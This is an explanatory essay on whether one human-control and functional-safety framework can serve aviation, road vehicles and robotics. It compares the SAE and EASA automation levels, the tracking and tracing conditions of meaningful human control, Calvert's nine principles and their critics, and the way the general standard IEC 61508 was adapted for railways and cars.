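# Domain-agnostic and domain-specific safety requirements for autonomous systems: can one control framework serve aviation, road vehicles and robotics?

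## What counts as a general or a domain-specific requirement for human control?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can carry out a task without a person operating it. Factory robots, driverless taxis and much of the automation aboard airliners fit that description to some degree, and governments and standards bodies have written rules to keep people in charge of all of them. These rules developed separately for aviation, road vehicles and industrial robotics. Each of these is a domain, a field of use with its own machines, hazards, regulators and standards. As the same computing methods, especially machine learning, have spread to all three, some researchers and lawmakers have proposed domain-agnostic rules, which would apply to any autonomous system, whatever its technology or place of use. A domain-specific rule has wording, limits or tests that depend on one kind of machine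 and its surroundings.

It is not always obvious whether a rule is general or domain-specific. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a standard that Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, intends for use across domains. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes what is almost certainly the same standard, UL 4600, as specific to autonomous vehicles. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on which part of the standard one considers. The drafters reconciled UL 4600's definitions with safety standards from other fields, but also kept them compatible with two standards for cars.

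### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A robot arm swinging through a space where people work is a hazard. The risk depends on how often someone stands there and how hard the arm would hit.

Definitions vary even within one domain. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, defines harm as injury to people and attributes hazards to malfunctions. UL 4600 also counts damage to property or the environment, and the death of an animal, as losses. Koopman and Widen point out that carmakers working to ISO 26262 also tend to deal with one hazard at a time, while UL 4600 requires the risk of the whole vehicle to be acceptable.

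Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing safely. It covers a braking computer that crashes, but not a camera that works as intended and still cannot see a pedestrian behind a parked van. Carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for shortfalls of that kind.

Engineers give each safety function an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously they must build it and how rarely it may fail. The grades are called SIL or PL for machinery, ASIL for cars and DAL for aircraft, and the methods for assigning them also differ. An ASIL depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how controllable it is, meaning how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. This formula assumes a human driver, and Koopman and Widen see a problem in applying the controllability factor to a vehicle without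 one.

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk. Standstill usually qualifies for a robot arm, but it may not for a driverless taxi. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the car had made no dangerous move and might have stopped where it was to avoid a possible crash. Nobody showed that any of these incidents injured a person, but the car's safe state did not cover the risk of blocking a fire engine.

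McDermid and colleagues add two conditions to the plain definition of "autonomous". The machine's surroundings must be complex, changing or only partly observable, and its goals must be only partly specified. These conditions separate a self-driving taxi in city traffic from London's Docklands Light Railway, whose automated trains run on fenced tracks under a signalling system.

### Three activities that people call control

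SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the "levels" of self-driving, strongly discourages casual use of the word "control" because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. It also notes that saying a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left.

On an ordinary trip, nobody operates a driverless taxi in the sense of steering or braking, though an employee in a remote office may supervise it and help if it gets stuck. Many other people have also shaped what it does. The manufacturer set the streets, speeds and weather in which it may drive (its operational design domain, or ODD), the fleet company decides where it waits for passengers, and a regulator approved it for use on the road.

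A law requiring "human control" of that taxi would be impossible to meet if control meant operating it. If control meant supervising, it would be arguable whether the taxi met the law, and if it meant shaping, the law would be almost trivial to meet, since every machine has a designer. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control try to make the shaping sense more demanding by asking whether the machine responds to human reasons and whether some capable person answers for it.

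### Four levels of wording

Rules also differ in how specific they are. A principle states an aim. An objective states a result that a developer must achieve but lets the developer choose how. A requirement specifies a property that an engineer can build and an inspector can check. A test threshold sets the number that separates a pass from a fail and specifies how to measure it.

Real documents often blur these levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates some of them in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which previews future rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other parts of aviation. The paper lists objectives and, under many of them, "anticipated means of compliance". One objective is for the applicant to determine what the AI-based system is, taking into account the definitions used in each part of aviation. According to the note beneath it,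 a system aboard an aircraft is a combination of items that together perform a function, while a system in air traffic management also includes procedures and human resources. By those definitions, an air traffic controller is part of the system and a pilot is not, so a sentence about a person's power over "the system" means something different for each of them.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with the requirement "a person must be able to stop the system". As a principle, it applies equally well to a factory robot arm, a driverless taxi and an airliner. The table outlines how it changes at more specific levels.

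| | Factory robot arm | Robotaxi | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A person must be able to stop the system | A person must be able to stop the system | A person must be able to stop the system |
| Objective | The arm halts before it hurts someone | The car comes to rest without endangering passengers or traffic | The automation lets go and the pilots fly on to a landing |
| Requirement | A stop button within reach overrides every other command | A passenger can demand a stop, and the car picks the place | The pilots can override or disconnect the automation at any time |
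| What a threshold would measure | Time and arm travel after the button press | Delay, braking rate and resting place | Force on the controls, height lost, time to take over |

"The system" means the machine in a factory but the automation in a cockpit, because an airliner in flight cannot stop. EASA gives the example of a pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs away after the automation has decided to land. Who counts as "a person" also differs, since anyone near a robot should be able to press its stop button, but no one would give airline passengers an equivalent control.

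The robotaxi falls between the two. SAE International describes a passenger pulling an emergency lever, after which the car either reaches a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state, for example on the hard shoulder) or stops in its path. If the vehicle also has a steering wheel and the passenger asks to drive, the automation may delay handing over control until the car is out of a tight bend or a closely spaced convoy. That delay makes the handover safer, whereas a robot's stop button would be defective if it delayed the stop.

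The domain-specific thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in their values, so a limit on a robot arm's travel cannot be converted into a limit on an aircraft's altitude. The general principle of human control holds for aircraft, road vehicles and robots because it leaves "person", "stop" and "system" undefined.

Requirements at the lower levels also depend on where a machine is used, not just on its type. McDermid and colleagues observe that a humanoid robot assisting residents of a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory, yet the hazards and remedies differ. A sudden stop that protects a factory worker could drop a resident the robot is helping to stand.

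### Why a driving level is not an aviation level

Road transport and aviation both have numbered scales for the human role, but these may not provide a common language. The aviation column below combines the subdivisions in EASA's 2024 concept paper with the wording of EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, whose scale begins at 0.

| Number | SAE: the person's role in a car | EASA: the person's role alongside an AI system |
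|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency help | Has no direct interaction with the AI, which handles information unconnected with decisions |
| 1 | Drives, while the car handles either steering or speed | Decides, with the AI supplying information or suggestions |
| 2 | Watches the road and supervises, while the car handles both | Oversees the AI's decisions and actions and can override any of them |
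| 3 | Need not watch, but must take over on request | Steps in only on an alert (3A), or is absent (3B) |
| 4 | Is a passenger, within the car's stated conditions of use | (no such level) |
| 5 | Is a passenger wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | (no such level) |

SAE levels depend on who drives and who takes over when something fails, while EASA levels depend on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. A cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is SAE Level 1. If it used machine learning and were classified under EASA's scheme, it would probably be 2A, because it chooses and makes speed changes itself but the driver can override every one. A robotaxi at SAE Level 4 would probably be 3A if a remote operator could stop it in response to an alert, and 3B if nobody could.

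An SAE level applies to the feature in use, so a car can pass through several levels in one trip, whereas an EASA level is fixed and reflects the most that the system can do. Under the 2024 concept paper, only systems that contain machine learning receive an EASA level. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, notes that simple tasks can be highly automated without AI. For example, a conventional autopilot can hold an aircraft on course for hours and have no EASA AI level.

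Neither scale measures what a person does. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is engaged is still the user who is ready to take over, because the level describes the manufacturer's design intent. A higher SAE level also does not mean that a machine is safer or more intelligent. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is harder to build.

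Readers rank the SAE levels of driving automation anyway. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) review complaints that the scale encourages this and barely accounts for driving shared between human and machine or for the setting in which a vehicle is used. They also ran a workshop, though with only seven experts. They conclude that the scale needs revising but that a clearly better one is hard to propose.

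People adapt the SAE scheme to other fields, with some changes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts it to business software, a transfer it describes as "not mechanical". It replaces the vehicle's operating conditions with the range of situations for which a policy is valid, and pulling over with a rollback to an earlier stable state. Both versions include a bounded area of competence and a safe action on leaving it, but everything an inspector could check had to be rewritten for software.

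### Where the wording could be shared

It is therefore more useful to ask at which of the four levels one wording can serve aircraft, cars and robots, and what drawbacks sharing has there, than to ask whether safety rules can be shared at all. One drawback is vagueness. McDermid and colleagues find that generic frameworks for autonomous systems generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. Shared wording can also contain hidden assumptions, such as the driver in the ASIL formula. Separate wording has drawbacks too. A company that sells one vision system to makers of cars and drones must justify it twice in two vocabularies, and a lesson from an accident in one field can take years to reach another.

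Those who favour a single framework argue that safety problems in different domains have common causes. McDermid and colleagues think the most basic difficulty is that a machine now makes decisions without the understanding of context that people have, which is equally true on a runway and in a warehouse. Their method is general, but its first step is to define the setting in which the system will be used. It leads to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in that setting.

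Advocates of separate frameworks argue that if hazards depend on the setting, numerical limits must too, and that a rule without numbers gives an inspector little to enforce. Even within aviation, EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that it was not suggesting they adopt one regulatory model unchanged, and recommended common questions, terms and expectations about evidence.

The remaining position is to share general requirements across domains and add separate requirements for each one, and EASA is building something like this. Its first proposed AI rules, from November 2025, set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply them to individual aviation domains, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. This is an easy test of the idea, because those domains are all branches of aviation, such as aerodromes, and one agency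 regulates them all. Cars and factory robots have other regulators, and someone would have to write the general requirements for all of them.

Someone would also have to decide which requirements count as general. One candidate is that the person in charge can intervene at any time. This holds for EASA's Levels 1 and 2, but draft guidance published in June 2026 extends to Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026).

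## Can principles for human control be stated without naming a technology?

A rule that the person in charge can intervene at any time fails when that person is absent. A general principle therefore needs another basis, and the best candidate is responsibility. Responsibility for what a machine does is about people, so there seems to be little reason for it to depend on whether the machine drives or flies. If a theory can explain what makes a pilot responsible for what an autopilot does, the same conditions ought to cover a robot technician or a taxi fleet manager. This is the strongest case for principles that name no technology, and its supporters usually have the theory of meaningful human control (MHC) in mind.

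### From weapons to a general theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with making the phrase central to that debate. Before governments first discussed a ban on such weapons at the United Nations in May 2014, Article 36 circulated a memorandum on meaningful human control that did not define the term. According to the blog Duck of Minerva, the aim was to start a discussion.

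The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" excludes token involvement. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in a decision but hardly controls it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer from an American think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) identified three components in what advocates were asking for. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful, and proper design, testing and training should give them effective control. These components assume a weapon and an operator, so they would need rewriting for a driverless taxi.

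*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) states conditions for human control without referring to a weapon or an operator. It starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. In that theory, a responsible person acts through a mental process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may know that they ought to help a stranger in danger outside and still be unable to leave the house, because their decision process does not respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing fails the second condition, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

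Responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The word comes from Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would have dropped it had the facts been different. A system can therefore give correct answers and still fail to track. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf. Tracking failed because the program was responding to the background, not to the animal the users cared about.

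Ownership becomes tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will take the moral decisions. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they lack proper training. Tracing fails even though no one intends any misuse, because no one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it.

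Neither condition mentions a kind of machine or requires anybody to be nearby. The relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator. On this account, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could still satisfy tracking if the city gave such cars separate lanes. The conditions also fit aviation, where airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in a split-second emergency but can override. A pilot who never checked whether the system would let them do their duty may be responsible for a later collision, even if they could do nothing by then. If the engineers had made such a check impossible, the responsibility would trace back to them.

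Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls the two-condition framework "domain neutral" and lists applications to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes, autonomous vehicles and military drones.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that this generality has a drawback. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. Both conditions for meaningful human control hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. It is also incomplete as a safety rule, because it ensures that somebody answers for the harm but does not necessarily make the harm unlikely.

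### How Calvert derived his framework

An engineer still has to turn tracking and tracing into a design. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, tries to show how to do this for any autonomous system in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), and describes the result as domain-agnostic.

He began by reviewing work on MHC in defence, automated driving and healthcare, which he picked from a shortlist of seven safety-critical domains. He then reviewed five related concepts:

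- meaningful human certification, which would certify both machines and the people in charge of them
- responsibility and accountability, including research on trustworthy autonomous systems
- comprehensive human oversight, a scheme for weapons that covers technology, its users and its governance before, during and after deployment
- contestable AI, which lets people challenge automated decisions
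- value sensitive design, which brings human values into the design process from the start.

Six experts advised Calvert on which concepts to include. He broke all this material into components, merged them into nine principles and built a framework around those. He collected no data, and he does not report asking the experts, or engineers in any industry, whether the finished principles worked.

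Calvert's three review domains did not include civil aviation or manufacturing. He names manufacturing and energy as fields he could have added, and explains that research on MHC was most advanced in the three he chose. Choosing domains this way is sensible for finding literature on MHC, but it gives weak support for the claim that MHC applies everywhere, because the domains where the idea has not caught on are the most likely to show where it does not fit. Calvert also found no explicit MHC framework in healthcare yet, since a clinician is always clearly in charge, so the detailed material comes from only two domains, weapons and cars.

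### The nine principles

The wording of the principles is the same in Calvert's preprint as in the journal version of August 2025, which mainly changed the abstract and introduction. In brief, they are:

- Distal and proximal control. Analysts should separate people close to the machine in operation, such as a driver, from designers, regulators and society, who influence it from a distance and over longer periods. (A summary table in the paper swaps the labels and calls distal control "operational", evidently by mistake.)
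- Tracing. Some knowledgeable person must be able to act, appreciate what the system can and cannot do, and accept their own moral role.
- Tracking. The system must act in line with human reasons and intentions, and people must be able to contest how well it does so.
- An integrated system perspective. Developers must state how far "the system" extends, identify its parts, including institutions, and test them.
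- Evaluation and design. MHC should guide the design of new systems and also serve to assess existing ones.
- Distal and proximal updating. People must be able to correct the machine, or the human role, in the light of experience.
- Co-creation. A broad range of affected people should take part in design and evaluation.
- Joint human-machine control. The roles of operator and machine must be explicit, whether they act together or take turns.
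- Redundancy. Critical systems need safeguards in case something fails.

Redundancy is the one principle that Calvert added as a result of his review. He notes that MHC theory contained no such idea. The principle resembles the built-in safeguards of contestable AI, a field mostly about decision-making software. Airliners have carried duplicate systems for decades, so a review of civil aviation could have supplied a more detailed version.

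The framework arranges everyone with influence in three layers. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. The middle layer contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the machine's working environment. Government, regulators and society form the outer layer, and they usually exert influence only after something prompts them. For example, if driverless taxis keep blocking fire engines, residents may complain, a regulator may impose a condition, and the manufacturer may then have to change the software.

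Calvert calls that software change explicit distal updating, where someone outside decides to alter the machine or retrain its user. Implicit proximal updating happens through experience, as a user gets to know the machine or a machine-learning system adjusts itself. He counts both as ways to increase human control. This is easy to accept when the user learns but debatable when the machine does, because a system that keeps learning in service gradually becomes different from the one inspectors approved.

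### A robot arm, a robotaxi and an airliner

Calvert does not work through these three machines. The table applies his principles to them and notes what a developer would get from each.

| Principle | Robot arm | Robotaxi | Airliner | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distal and proximal control | Worker beside the arm; firm that installed it | Passenger and remote staff; manufacturer | Pilots; manufacturer and aviation authority | An instruction: list who has influence, and from where |
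| Tracing | A technician who knows the arm's limits and answers for the installation | Someone at the company, since passengers have no training | The captain, if training covers the automation's limits | An instruction: find this person or change the design |
| Tracking | Responds to a person in its path | Obeys traffic law and makes way for fire engines | Follows the pilots' intentions | A blank: whose reasons, and how reliably? |
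| Integrated system | Arm, tool, fence and conveyor | Car, remote office, maps and streets | Aircraft, crew, airline and air traffic control | A blank: where does the system end? |
| Evaluation and design | Check before first use and after changes to the line | Check before launch and on the road | Check before approval and in service | An instruction, without a pass mark |
| Updating | New program; more experienced worker | New software for the whole fleet | Approved software change; pilot retraining | An instruction for outside changes; a blank for self-learning |
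| Co-creation | Factory workers | Cyclists, disabled passengers, fire crews | Pilots, cabin crew, controllers | An instruction: consult them |
| Joint control | Who may restart the arm | Whether a passenger can do more than ask for a stop | When the pilots fly and when the automation does | A blank: who does what? |
| Redundancy | A second circuit that cuts the power | Backup brakes and steering | Duplicate computers and two pilots | A blank: how much is enough? |

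The usable instructions concern people and procedures. A company could appoint a competent person, consult its workers and schedule regular reviews without changing how its robot arm moves. A developer who reads a principle about the machine's own behaviour mostly learns that somebody has to make a decision.

Calvert says much the same. He considers the form of joint control too dependent on the application to generalise, and he expects redundancy requirements to differ between technologies and between legal systems. Tracking requires developers to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system, and he treats the technical work of making a machine respond to those reasons as outside the scope of his paper. He also says that research on measuring meaningful human control seems very domain-specific.

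Calvert suggests how to adapt the principles to a domain. Developers should first identify the domain's constraints and map the principles onto its processes. They should then build in the domain's decisions and risk controls, including the points at which a person must step in. Finally, they should test the result with regulators, practitioners and others affected, and revise it. In Calvert's example of medical software, a physician approves each diagnosis before treatment starts, and the program alerts clinicians when its confidence is low.

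The example comes from one of the domains he had already reviewed, and its solution is hard to apply in other domains. A pilot could approve a change of route as a physician approves a diagnosis, but nobody could approve every touch of a robotaxi's brakes. Even within medicine, the example leaves a central question to developers, who must define whether the physician, the hospital or the software company bears ultimate responsibility.

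### Objections from the weapons debate

The best-known complaint is that the principles are detached from practice. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof writes that "abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context". Her research on military targeting drew on conversations with more than 50 practitioners. She describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch, probably without seeing the target. The bomb then steers itself using satellite guidance.

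For Ekelhof, whether this pilot has meaningful control is probably the wrong question. Control is spread over many people who act at different times, but discussion of meaningful human control (MHC) had focused on the operator and the weapon. She allows that the concept could help set a threshold for acceptable conduct, provided it accounts for this distribution.

An early contributor to the concept of MHC, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, replies that it never meant physical control of a weapon and always included the processes and rules that people create to manage war. Calvert accepts Ekelhof's point and includes the people whom a focus on the pilot leaves out, calling them distal actors. Both replies address the narrow focus on the operator, but they do less about the abstraction. Ekelhof discovered who controls what in an F-16 mission by studying how air forces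 choose targets. With a principle of considering distal actors, she would have known where to look, but she would still have needed that study to learn who those actors were and what they controlled.

Another worry is that people have never agreed on what meaningful human control (MHC) means. Calvert reports that Horowitz and Scharre criticised continued use of the term without consensus or a clear route to application. In a statement to the UN talks in April 2015, their think tank described how people control existing weapons but left open whether governments should adopt the concept (CNAS, 2015). Georgetown Law notes that the United States objected to the term. Rival terms continue to appear. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", on the grounds that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit their abilities so that people can control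 them.

Calvert replies that the foundations of MHC are now firm, that rival concepts largely agree with it, and that its breadth, once a weakness, is now a strength, though he grants that some scholars will disagree. He is partly right, because tracking and tracing have given researchers a shared vocabulary that the weapons talks lacked in 2014. But much of the agreement comes from Delft, where Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven, Calvert and Kozlovski all published this work. Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence of consensus than adoption of MHC by, for example, a robot manufacturer and an aviation authority would be.

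Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, raises the most radical objection. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes demanding "meaningful human certification" instead. In her view, people in combat are already very far from meaningful control because they work under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake. Some autonomous weapons, meanwhile, reliably hit fixed, well-mapped targets and go wrong only when a person makes an error, such as entering the wrong targeting information. She wants designers to divide tasks between people and machines so that the combination makes fewer mistakes than people alone.

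Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of human control. The person who certifies a system is a distal actor in the tracing chain, so the two proposals agree. He concedes that certification gives a clearer basis for legal accountability, but points to problems it has not solved, such as how well a system must perform and how engineers can test it rigorously enough.

This reply answers the objection but weakens the idea of meaningful human control. If a certifier's signature counts towards such control, a machine that nobody supervises can qualify through certification alone, and it becomes harder to say what would not qualify. Cummings's proposal does not support technology-free principles either, because "better than a human" has no meaning until someone specifies the task, the conditions and the human. Landing an airliner in a crosswind and picking parts out of a bin need different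 tests, so most of the certification work would still have to be done separately in each domain.

### Could any design break the principles?

Calvert hopes that MHC can guide the refinement of laws such as the EU's AI Act. A requirement has to rule something out, so it matters whether anyone could break his principles. The charge that MHC is empty is familiar in the weapons debate, and Amoroso and Tamburrini refer to it in the title of their paper, *Filling the Empty Box*.

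One way to test a principle is to imagine a machine that violates it. No machine could violate the distinction between distal and proximal control, because every machine has a designer. Only an analyst could ignore the distinction, and the same is true of the integrated system perspective. Both principles are good advice for studying machines, but a law that imposed them on machines would not rule out any machine.

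Tracking comes closer to being a requirement. As stated, it excludes very little, because almost any working machine responds to somebody's reasons, including those of a commander who orders an unlawful attack. Once someone specifies the reason a machine must respond to, a design can fail, as the husky classifier did. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a regulator would have to set a threshold as well.

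Even that may not be enough, because reasons do not always favour a single action, as Kozlovski points out. An autonomous vehicle should get its passenger home in time for a football match, but it should also drive smoothly, obey the law and respect road etiquette. After weighing everything relevant, its designers may find several acceptable choices and no best one. They cannot use tracking to choose among these, so they have to set a priority themselves, and an inspector could not show from the principle alone that they had set the wrong one.

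Tracing is the best evidence that a requirement can be general and still have substance. A weapon fails it if the programmers understand the system but are indifferent to their responsibility, while the commanders take their responsibility seriously but don't understand the system. A robotaxi company organised in the same way would also fail, and an inspector could discover this by interviewing people, without knowing much about weapons or cars. It is less clear how much someone must "understand". Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says that MHC is deliberately vague here so that it can adapt to different settings. Anyone who has read the manual might pass a lenient version of the test, while perhaps nobody could pass a strict one for a large neural network. Each domain would have to choose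 how much understanding to require, though the weapon and the robotaxi company described above would fail at any level.

Calvert summarises a compromise that Amoroso and Tamburrini offer for weapons, in which rules take an "if-then" form. The "if" part states what the mission is, where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part states what a person must do. The same form could serve a robot arm or an airliner equally well, but the specific conditions and duties would all be different, and most of the disagreement would be about them.

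### Attempts to measure it

Published tests of Calvert's nine principles as a set are hard to find. Researchers have tested tracking, tracing and ideas derived from them, mostly in cars. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues applied the two conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which considers the method for use with software, the interviews showed where drivers' expectations differed from reality and where drivers did not consistently follow the rules for using the system. The researchers had to develop criteria specific to the case, and the method located failures but did not produce a compliance score.

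A more direct attempt is a driving-simulator experiment by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, with Calvert among the co-authors. They used four properties that one of the team, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing in an earlier paper:

- a clear definition of the conditions, including moral ones, in which the system may work
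- compatible understanding between person and machine
- enough ability and authority for the person to control the outcome
- a link from the machine's actions to someone aware of their responsibility.

The experiment held the first of these constant, and questionnaires covered parts of the rest.

Twenty-four people from the Delft area, aged 23 to 36, drove along a virtual country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. They could steer but not brake. In each automated run, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision unless the driver stepped in. In one mode, driver and automation both pushed on the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation gave way whenever the driver pushed hard enough, and took over again after the driver let go. After each run, drivers rated how much they had felt in control, responsible and understood by the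 car.

The team predicted 15 links between these ratings and drivers' measured behavior, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Another link was statistically significant but the opposite of what the team predicted, as drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed real effects, and George and colleagues present it as a trial of the method.

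Even the one confirmed link poses a problem for tracking. The automation followed a path recorded in advance and could not adapt to anyone's intentions, so drivers who felt that it understood them were mistaken. George and colleagues rightly conclude that feeling in control does not show that a person is in control. A regulator therefore could not use a satisfaction survey to establish that a car tracks its driver's reasons.

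A further problem with scores is how to combine their parts. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates human control on five dimensions. It gives 30% of the weight to the ability to override the system, 25% each to understanding and predicting it, and 10% each to having time to intervene and being able to audit decisions afterwards. The weights are illustrative, and the paper reports finding no published study that had asked people for relative weights on these dimensions. There is little reason to expect one set of weights to suit every system. Time to intervene might deserve far more than 10% for an airliner close to the ground, and rather less for a robot arm behind a fence.

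George and colleagues also generalised their procedure into steps that name no technology, which they suggest manufacturers could use to produce evidence for safety cases. The first step is to find a situation in which the operator's reasons and the automation's behaviour may conflict. For a car, this meant creating a scenario with a road, a motorcyclist and a steering wheel that pushes back against the driver.

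## What happened when one general safety standard was adapted to different industries?

Safety engineers have long experience with a general procedure that each industry completes for itself. In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and computer-based protective systems in any application. One of its main aims was to let other committees derive standards for their own industries. The railway and car industries did so, while aviation wrote its standards separately.

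### A plant and its guard

IEC 61508 comes from a committee on industrial process control, and its basic model is a plant with separate protection against hazards. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explained the method on behalf of Britain's safety regulator. For example, if a chemical vessel could burst from excess pressure, engineers first estimate how often it would burst with only its ordinary pressure controller in place, and what harm would follow. They then decide what frequency would be tolerable. Protective measures must reduce the estimated frequency to that level. A mechanical relief valve may provide part of the reduction, and a safety function must provide the rest. This function is typically an electronic system separate from the controller that acts when something goes wrong.

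If F₀ is the frequency of the accident without the safety function and Fₜ is the tolerable frequency, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of R = F₀ / Fₜ. It may therefore fail on no more than 1/R of the occasions when it is needed. An overview from IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with R = 80 would reduce this to one death about every 800 years. That function falls in SIL 1, the lowest of four safety integrity levels. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the ranges for these levels in two forms, one for safety functions that act no more than about once a year and one for those that act more often or all the time.

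| Level | Failures per occasion when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Nobody may claim that a single electronic system performs better than the SIL 4 range. Engineers must also assume that the ordinary controller fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years, unless it too meets the standard. Without this limit, a company could overrate the controller and so understate how much the safety system must reduce the risk.

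These figures suit parts that wear out, such as relays, but a software mistake is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. According to the draft of a new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), engineers cannot in general put a probability on such failures, yet developers who meet every requirement may still claim the target figure. For software, a SIL therefore mostly describes how people worked. The requirements follow a lifecycle from the first concept through hazard analysis, design, installation and testing to operation, modification and scrapping.

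IEC 61508, the general standard, leaves some important decisions to each industry. It does not set a SIL for any application, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of the application, and Brown notes that it gives no specific guidance on what risk is tolerable. It also has very few rules about what an operator should be able to do, although it has detailed rules for how engineers should work. According to the draft, a person can form part of a safety system, but the text does not cover human factors in detail.

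### Railways kept the numbers

European railways adapted IEC 61508 in three standards. EN 50126 covers the lifecycle of a railway system, including its reliability; EN 50128 covers software; and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling. Engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard, such as two trains on the same stretch of track, then divide that rate among the functions that prevent it. The four SILs have the same ranges of dangerous failures per hour as in IEC 61508, so a SIL 4 signalling function may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours.

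Railway signalling works continuously, so the column for guards that act once a year matters much less. EN 50129 also requires a safety case, whereas IEC's draft only mentions one as a possible way to show conformity. For the most critical software, the railway standards highly recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a program. Aviation's software standard does not recommend them even at its top level, according to Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement*, a presentation for a French cross-industry working group.

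The standard was probably easy to adapt to railways because signalling resembles the guard at the chemical plant. Signalling is separate from the trains' motors and can usually respond to trouble by stopping the trains.

### Cars changed how engineers grade a hazard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011, for passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road-safety agency, describes it as an adaptation of IEC 61508. The carmakers kept the lifecycle, the early hazard analysis and the idea of four grades, which they called ASIL A to D.

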